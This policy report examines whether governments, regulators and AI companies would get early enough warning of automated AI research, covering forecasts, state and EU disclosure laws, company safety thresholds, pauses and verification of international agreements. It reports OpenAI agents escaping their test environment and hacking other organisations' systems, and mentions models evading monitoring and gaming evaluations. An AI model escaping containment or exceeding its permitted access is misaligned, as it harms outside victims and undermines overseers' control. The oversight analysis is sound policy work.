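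Chan and colleagues tentatively extend the time-horizon trend and project that AI would complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They use a doubling time of about three months, based on the trend since 2024, while Fist and Khan cite the same METR data and use seven months. With Tadepalli's doubling time of 131 days, a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 would grow to about six working months by mid-2028, but with the longer-run average of 196 days it would reach less than two. An AI that finished such projects half the time would still leave people to handle the failures, so this milestone should come well before full automation.

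| Forecast | Made in | Method | End point | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Company goal | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Scenario | Superintelligence | End of 2027 |
| METR | February 2026 | Eight-parameter model | Over 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
| Clark | May 2026 | Judgement from benchmarks and papers | Leading model trains its successor | 60% by end of 2028 |
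| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Time-horizon trend | Research projects of several months | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Several extrapolations and a simulation | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues expect a harder milestone at an earlier date than Chan and colleagues do, so the two groups disagree by more than the difference between their dates.

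Past forecasts give some guidance on whom to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. If Amodei's one to two years also takes one to three times as long, the range runs from January 2027 to January 2032. Todd's test covers a short period of fast progress, so it is weak evidence about when the last few percent of research work will be automated.

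### What researchers expected in 2025

In interviews, AI researchers have described the stages of automation but given few dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up researchers who still check everything, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle. Predictions diverged beyond that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

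Four of the interviewees measured progress by task length, from the one- to two-hour tasks AI could do at the time to autonomous research projects of 40 hours or more. If the time horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and kept doubling every 131 days, it passed 40 hours around the end of September. But up to July, people at OpenAI still often intervened in much shorter tasks. Measured task length seems to have grown faster than the independence the interviewees expected to come with it.

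The sample leans towards people who take the question seriously. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion". The participants' answers are better evidence about the order of events than about how likely the final event is. They also bear on how much warning outsiders would get. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

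### The assumption that moves the date most

Estimates of the time left after December 2026 range from two months, at Lifland and colleagues' earliest date, to between five and six years in METR's model. Some of this spread comes from uncertainty about how fast AI improves. In Tadepalli's formula, raising the doubling time from 131 days to 196 lengthens the wait by half. Uncertainty about how improvement turns into automated work contributes much more. Changing the tail index alone lengthens the wait for 99% automation from 14 months to 51, and the two curves through Anthropic's figures give waits of less than ten months and more than seven years.

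Kwa found the same sensitivity in the AI Futures Project's earlier model. Changing a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Estimates of today's share matter less. If Anthropic's staff are four times as productive, the share by Kwa's definition is already 75%, but a 99% share would still be two to six years away at the model's starting rates.

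Another measurement from Anthropic, graded the same way in February 2027, would narrow the range. The share should be about 45% if AI keeps taking over a quarter of the remaining work every six months, 55% under Tadepalli's lowest tail index, 79% under his central estimate, and about 92% if the odds keep multiplying as they did in 2026. Lifland and colleagues' earliest date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is also February 2027.

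## Who can see the signal

The fourth premise of the argument for advance warning is that the people who must act see the measure. Outsiders learn about the automation of AI research almost entirely from what companies choose to release, and CSET calls this information patchy. Anthropic's next measurement of how much of its research is led by AI would help only the people who receive it.

### How news of a jump would spread

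Suppose a company starts using a new model for its own research on 1 February, and within a few weeks the share of research work that AI leads rises from 30% to 50%. Full automation follows on 1 December, ten months after the company started using the model.

Staff would notice within days, because agents would start finishing work that used to need several corrections. But each person would see only one team's work and might think that week's tasks were easier. Managers see totals, and might have the new figure by 15 March if the company grades a sample of February's work and checks the grades with staff.

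Outside evaluators see what the company gives them. If the company sends an evaluator a risk report containing the figure on 1 May, the evaluator learns of the jump three months after it began. A published review might take another three months, as METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did.

California requires large AI companies to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The April summary might describe an assessment from January, before the new model arrived. The July summary would then be the first to cover that model, and the company would not have to include the share.

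The public and foreign governments mostly see released models. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). With the same delay, the new model would come out on 1 August. Its test scores would show that it was better than the last one, but not how much of the company's research it led.

| Who | When | What they learn | Time left |
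| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Early February | Their own team's work has changed | 10 months |
| Managers | 15 March | The share has risen from 30% to 50% | 8.5 months |
| Outside evaluator | 1 May | The share, if the company provides it | 7 months |
| California | 1 July | A summary of a risk assessment, perhaps without the share | 5 months |
| Public and foreign governments | 1 August | A better model is on sale | 4 months |

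The dates are illustrative, but a real case was similar. Anthropic published its February and August 2026 figures for AI-led work together in September, so outsiders learned of the whole rise at once, about seven months after it began.

Most of these delays come from reporting calendars and release schedules, which don't automatically shorten when research speeds up. If full automation came five months after the jump, California's summary would arrive on the same day, and the public would see the model a month later. The company might also never release the model, as many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected.

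Foreign governments can also spy. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to collect information on Chinese AI executives, research leads and computer systems, so that they can warn of imminent risks from China. It also expects AI companies' research advances to become more valuable to intelligence services as automation proceeds. A government might learn of a jump early this way but be unable to share the information without exposing its source.

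### State laws in California and New York

Two US state laws, California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027), explicitly address internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own AI systems before or without public release. Neither requires companies to report what share of their AI research is automated.

The Californian law, *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), applies its fullest requirements to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

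SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A jump in the automated share of AI research from 30% to 50% meets none of these criteria, so a company could truthfully report that catastrophic risk remained low and leave the jump out. A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures.

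The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. They must report that a model deceived them to escape monitoring only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked into other organisations' systems. According to the Institute for Progress, neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

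The Californian summaries are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't request them. A separate clause lets the state pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't mention the summaries. A summary that included the share might therefore go no further than the office that received it.

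Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find further weaknesses in both laws. Both require companies to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A new model might start with ten researchers and spread to a thousand with no clear day when extensive use began.

Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily through February. By March it may be much more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to matter. Twenty changes that each improved a system by 2% would make it almost 50% better.

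Regulators receive summaries without the test data behind them, and neither law gives them a way to check the summaries. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but regulators will rarely be able to spot one without the data.

New York's law was broader when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). As in California, the reports must state whether an incident involved internal use (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The shorter deadline doesn't help outsiders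 see a rise in the share of AI research that is automated, because such a rise doesn't count as an incident.

Two other features of the New York law could matter more. Large developers must register with the state and renew every two years, so officials will at least know which companies to question. The state's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make rules under the law, and could perhaps use it to ask for indicators that the law doesn't list.

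### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act doesn't say clearly whether it covers internal deployment, but Pistillo argues that it could. The Act applies to companies "putting into service" AI systems in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. An American company that let staff in its Paris office use an internal research agent might therefore come under the Act. Kwon and Casper add that the model inside the agent would probably come under it too, because the Act considers a general-purpose model to be on the market once its maker builds it into a system that is in service.

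The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A company could claim that its AI research system qualifies. Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption should not apply if the system speeds up work on commercial models, since that is product development. Pistillo thinks that research and testing before a system enters internal use arguably falls outside the Act, so a company could say that its research agent was still in testing. In May 2026, Pistillo still described the Act's coverage of internal deployment as an open question.

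The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to requiring companies to report the signal. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. For each model, signatories must write a report that describes how they have used it to develop other models and outlines how they plan to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

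Timing limits the value of these reports. Kwon and Casper point out that a company must submit the detailed report only when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. In the invented case, the EU might get better information than California, but only around 1 August, when everyone else could see the new model too.

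### The US voluntary framework

The US federal government may learn more than the states do. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare. In the invented case, that would move the date from 1 August to early July.

The government has kept the framework secret, so it is hard to say more. The White House said the framework had met its deadline of 1 August, but not what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

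Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the documents on 1 September. In the group's account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objects that the administration had not disclosed the participating companies or the framework's legal basis. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents.

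The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused the request in a letter of 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and claimed that all were exempt from release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The office cited the exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law and internal government discussions to withhold that document.

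Under this framework, officials may be receiving detailed figures on research automation or none at all. Congress, the states and allied governments can't tell which from the public record, so they can't rely on those officials to warn them. If the framework applies only to models that companies intend to release, it would also miss models kept for internal use.

### What METR's review added

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material to help it review the argument. Besides the staff survey's other weaknesses, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The survey covered only 16 people, so one answer was 6% of the total. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options,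 and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The lack of reports is useful evidence only because Opus 4.6 was on sale, so outsiders could try it. If a company used a model only internally, outsiders would have nothing to report, however much research the model had automated.

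A company can also limit a voluntary review by choosing what to share and when. METR's criticism became public about three months after the risk report, and Anthropic could keep developing its models in the meantime. The review improved the evidence and gave outsiders a second opinion, but METR had no power to demand more data or make the company wait.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on conversations with staff, and companies may object to how staff conduct them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

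The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have legitimate rules about secrets, and someone whose job is to inform an evaluator can break them. The effect on other staff may matter more for advance warning, because people who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably tell evaluators less, whatever the company intended. Clear written rules about what staff may share would help.

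Staff who report concerns have limited legal protection. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns. The Institute for Progress says the protections could apply when an employee reasonably believes that automated research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. An employee who had seen only a sudden rise in the share of research that is automated might not qualify.

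### Proposals for required indicators and embedded auditors

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. The fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms improve would help show whether an intelligence explosion had begun. The way a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI workers would help show whether one was likely. Companies would also report how they decide to widen the internal use of research systems, and any incidents involving those systems.

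Two bills in Congress would let the government see some of the signal. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries much like California's, according to the Institute for Progress. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would come much closer to capturing the signal. It would require a report when an internal model, "when unprompted", shows that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. However, researchers ask their agents to do research, so a company could argue that the ability had not appeared unprompted.

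Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties could depend on what a system does, such as whether a company relies on its work or lets it into sensitive infrastructure. A company would then gain nothing by calling the system experimental. Regulators would still have to rely on the company to report how it used the system. A limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

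Outsiders could also work inside the companies. Chan and colleagues compare this with American nuclear regulation, in which government inspectors work at power plants, and with federal bank supervision. In the invented case, an auditor who saw the internal grades when the managers did, on 15 March, would know of the jump three and a half months before California received its summary. The auditor could regrade a sample of the work. Chan and colleagues also suggest independently testing models before companies deploy them internally, which might reveal a model's research ability before the jump began.

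Auditors need skills that governments lack. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to place its own staff in AI companies. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the centre, a figure it had earlier proposed along with a staff of 184. It thinks managing a response to automated research would probably take much more.

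### Trade secrets, gaming and abuse by governments

Data on how an AI company divides its computing power could show competitors which methods it considers promising, and a government database of such data would be a target for spies. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle confidential data, although this requires secure facilities and trained staff. The Institute for Progress thinks leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the industry-wide technical metrics, but it would still keep some details of new breakthroughs out of public reports.

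Auditors could publish only averages across companies. But with three leading companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the average of the other two.

Companies could game the indicators. Kwon and Casper mention training models to pass evaluations, and the automated share would be even easier to manipulate because it depends on how strictly someone grades the work. In the earlier example, 27% of tasks scored 4 or above, but marking every task a quarter of a grade lower would cut that share to about 14%. A company might understate the share to avoid regulation or overstate it to attract investors. An auditor could catch either by regrading a random sample of tasks.

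Governments could also abuse what they learn. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Allen argues that the Trump administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Protect Democracy is suing the administration, so this is one side's view. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August 2026 that one measure against Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel measure under a different law. A duty to report figures gives officials less scope for abuse than a power to stop research, although a hostile official could still use the figures to choose a target.

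The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish most of the indicators but opposes a legal duty to do so. It would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management, and it thinks policy should avoid creating regulators that are easy to misuse. Companies will sometimes disclose without a law, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they published figures in September. But a company can stop publishing at any time, and it would have a strong commercial reason to stop if its lead in automated research became large.

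## Whether laboratories, regulators and verification bodies could act in time

The fifth premise of the argument for advance warning is that whoever has to act can respond in the time left. Response times range from hours, for a company switching off its own machines, to years, for states that want proof of what a rival's data centres are doing. Forecasts made in 2026 of the time until full automation range from two months to about six years. The warning could therefore be three years, one year or three months, and each would be long enough for a different set of actors.

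### How fast a company can stop

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the containers (sealed-off environments for code) used in training. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, used far less computing power while teams moved their work to the new environment. The company paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

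OpenAI responded almost immediately once it knew. It may have taken longer to notice the problem, since Reuters reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the company had missed its agent's intrusion into another company for about a week. The circumstances also favoured a quick response, because OpenAI's own systems were under attack and nobody outside had to agree to the shutdown. A rise in the automated share of research would put no such pressure on managers, who might welcome it.

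The limits that OpenAI set on 7 August slowed work on its new model, Astra, more than its research as a whole. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities as defined in OpenAI's safety framework, so the company confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% on Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of this computing power fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

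OpenAI expects that when a new control restricts one use of computing power, that computing power will shift to other uses. A company could therefore keep its best model out of its research and run just as many experiments with its second-best model. A limit on one model would slow research as a whole only if a second rule restricted how the company could use the freed chips.

Lasting controls set a laboratory back more than a short pause does. OpenAI's new safety monitoring increases computing requirements by about 20% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, the same chips would get about 17% less done. A company whose computing power doubled every seven months, as the world's does, would make up the loss in about eight weeks.

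### How much time a delay buys

Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, but on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the main phase of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and no incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment before it trained something more capable. A company that tried to reach the same standard only after an alarming signal would presumably need at least as long, so six weeks is a reasonable minimum for this kind of response.

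Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei and the AI Futures Project could both be right, since a company can lose ground to its competitors without much changing when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the delayed run, which starts in January, will use newer methods. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, six weeks of research makes that run nearly a quarter more efficient, which recovers part of the lost time.

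The delay may still be worthwhile for security. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is making another sacrifice by moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety and alignment.

Amodei proposes that all AI companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland estimated the effect of both versions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

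| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not estimated |

The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They grow at later milestones because a fixed wait holds back more progress when progress is faster. At ten times today's pace, 60 days is worth about 20 months of ordinary progress. Amodei compares the wait to a reactor's control rod, which fits because the wait sets a minimum length for each cycle of the feedback loop. Lifland's estimates generously assume that every incremental improvement has to wait. If the rule covered only large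 improvements, the wait would work less well, because a company could split its progress into changes too small to count.

The disagreement over whether these delays are enough is mostly about how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock reply that the proposed waits would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Since America's lead over China is much shorter, Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Amodei regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about the time required, no company could respond adequately alone, however quickly it acted.

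### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks are supposed to specify in advance what a company will do when its AI reaches a given capability level. The frameworks of the three leading American developers all include levels for research automation, but the 2025 versions define them differently.

| Company | Trigger | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
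| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI does the research itself, or progress runs five times faster than in 2024 for several months | Development stops until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a review before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security and the same review |
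| Anthropic | AI can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher | Stronger security and a written case that the risks from a misaligned model are acceptable |

Anthropic has since used a doubling of its pace of progress as its threshold, and in August the evidence was too imprecise to show whether the company had crossed it. So far the visible consequences have been a written argument about risk and an outside review. OpenAI's "High" level sounds close to the "research intern" that the company announced in September. In October, FutureSearch still treated a report by Google DeepMind that it had crossed one of its own automation thresholds as a future event.

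The time left to act depends on which trigger is used. Davidson's small calculation, in which progress speeds up as fewer tasks need people, gives a rough idea of how much. If AI takes five years to go from 20% to 100% of research tasks, progress reaches twice its normal speed about 23 months before full automation, and five times its normal speed less than four months before. A rule that requires progress to stay at least five times its normal speed for three months would be triggered about three weeks before full automation. If AI takes only one year to go from 20% to 100%, progress reaches twice its normal speed less than five months before full automation, and full automation arrives before the rule's three months are up.

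Evidence that AI is a superhuman researcher can also trigger OpenAI's "Critical" level earlier, but that evidence may be ambiguous. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the risk people are worried about.

Thresholds can work quickly when a company can test for an ability and knows how to respond. Preliminary evidence about hacking led to the August limits on Astra. Research automation is harder to test for, and the figures companies now publish about it have no agreed consequences. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which these figures would trigger limits. Anthropic could report next year that AI led 60% of its research, without having promised to do anything differently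 in that case.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger based on what staff understand. An independent auditor picks an important piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. They must know the design, the behaviour of the code and the process in depth, and be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows. If they fail, they must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release and require it to withdraw affected releases.

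This test could catch a loss of control before full automation, and comments from some staff suggest it would already find problems. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. If the people responsible for a company's contributions did not understand a tenth of them, auditing only 29 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such contribution.

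Audits are an imperfect warning because staff could prepare for the questions without understanding the wider system, and passing every audit would not show how soon AI could work alone. A failed audit also stops only one piece of work, so the company could move its computing power to another, as OpenAI did in August. Audits would be most useful as one condition among several, with a limit on total research activity if failures became common.

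### Emergency orders and new laws

Governments can act quickly when they already have the power they need. The US government took two such steps in June 2026, neither of which needed a new law. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, after twenty days off the market by the count in *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). On 26 June, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer.

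Both measures concerned products, however. An order to take a model off the market doesn't by itself stop the company's own researchers from using it, and they would be the ones automating AI research. Withdrawing a model might even free computing power for internal work. A government that wanted to limit the research would have to control internal training and use. Amodei proposes giving the government power to block either one, through a defined administrative process, when it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports the power but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

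New laws take much longer:

- California's first attempt to regulate the most advanced models began in February 2024 and ended in a veto that September. SB 53, its successor, took effect in January 2026, almost two years after the first bill.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it.
- The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years later.

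The two American laws mainly require disclosure, and a law that let officials halt research would probably face more opposition. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow to act.

Legislatures sometimes move faster after a disaster. The US Patriot Act, which widened police and surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress could act that quickly partly because officials had already sought many of the act's provisions. A rise in the automated share of AI research would put much less pressure on Congress than an attack, since it has no victims. Congress might well act quickly only after an accident, when it would be responding to the harm and would no longer need the warning from partial automation.

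### How long verification would take

Companies and governments may hesitate to slow down without proof that their rivals are doing the same. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to set the pace of progress across all companies.

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the computing power that each uses for automated AI research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such an agreement into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that each side's declared computing is what that side says it is, and that neither side is hiding chips or using known data centres for undeclared work. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this. Security features built into chips could log what the chips do. Devices outside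 the chips could copy the data passing between them, or measure their power use and compare it with the declared work. The other three methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

Countries don't want inspectors to see their models and data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check compliance without showing them. While a data centre runs, verification equipment records short digital fingerprints of its data and code, from which nobody can reconstruct the originals. The country being checked later supplies the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and secure. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints, test whether the work followed the rules, and report only the result.

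Some verification methods could start immediately, while others would take years to develop. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing security cameras at once, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but only if governments let them into the data centres. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, though Baker and colleagues warn that they may fail if few people know about a violation or if those people are loyal. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years, because makers would have to design them, produce the chips and put enough of them into use.

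Chip replacement would help only partly, because a country could use its older chips for secret research. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every seven months and every new chip had the features needed for verification, half of all capacity would have them after seven months and seven eighths after 21. The remaining eighth would equal the entire capacity that existed when the replacement started.

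The estimate of several months is for when the devices might exist, and a determined state might still be able to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect both built-in and external devices to be possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. One open problem is how to tell from the traffic between chips whether a data centre has run only the work it declared. Harack and colleagues give a longer estimate for the whole system. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they say a few years might be enough.

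By mid-2026, work on verification technology had barely moved beyond prototypes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, researchers had mostly agreed by August on what a minimum working system should include. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a hardware firm's account of its own work, describes pilot tests on a single rack of chips.

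Five years of serious effort starting now would end in late 2031. In the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. A real agreement on that schedule would have to begin with inspections and imperfect devices, before the best verification methods were ready, and improve its checks later. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group also says that starting with American regulation may be good, although international coordination comes first in the scenario.

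### What preparation changes

Preparing before a warning shortens the response to it. Suppose that building verification devices takes four months, testing them against attempts to cheat takes six, negotiating access takes eight, and installing them takes six. Done one after another, these steps take two years, so a one-year warning would be too short. If states have already built and tested the devices and agreed on access, only the six months of installation remain. If they have also installed the devices, they only need to switch them on.

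The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Baker and colleagues cite the crisis as evidence that shared danger can produce quick cooperation. But the three countries could act quickly because they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 and settled for what each could check from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections.

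*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to policy by proposing that the government decide beforehand which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what level. If a company crossed such a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or products that spread the benefits of existing AI. This would solve part of the problem that OpenAI met in August by specifying where the freed computing power should go. The paper also recommends that industry and government build a fully verifiable data centre and set up testbeds for verification hardware, both of which would be useful even if research automation stalled.

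Companies can prepare in the same way. OpenAI could restrict Astra in August partly because it had already made some research environments more secure. A company that had auditors in place, a list of the research it would stop first and a written rule for the spare chips could respond within days to a rise in the automated share of research. Without these, managers would have to design a response and argue about whether the signal was real during the weeks when the research was speeding up.

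Some preparation can't happen in advance, because nobody knows exactly what the dangerous systems will be like. A rule based on time horizons would already be out of date, since models have outgrown METR's test. Legislators could avoid this by giving an agency the power to set and revise thresholds, as New York's law may already do. The agency would need technical staff before the warning arrived, and it could misuse the power.

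### What a false alarm costs

Acting on a false alarm wastes money and time, and sometimes trust. An alarm could prove false if research sped up for a few months and then ran short of computing power, or if the automated share stalled at 90%. A company that had stopped its best research would lose ground to competitors that had carried on. Customers would lose a product, as some did for twenty days in June. Fist and colleagues add that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new treatments for disease. They also worry that fear could lead to badly designed policies, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

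Suppose one alarm in ten is true, and a company pauses for six weeks each time. On average it would lose 54 weeks to nine false alarms before the first true one. That is far longer than the lead American companies usually have over each other, which is a few months, so a company acting alone would probably stop responding to alarms. Rules that apply to every company in a country remove much of this disadvantage, but those companies would still be racing companies in other countries.

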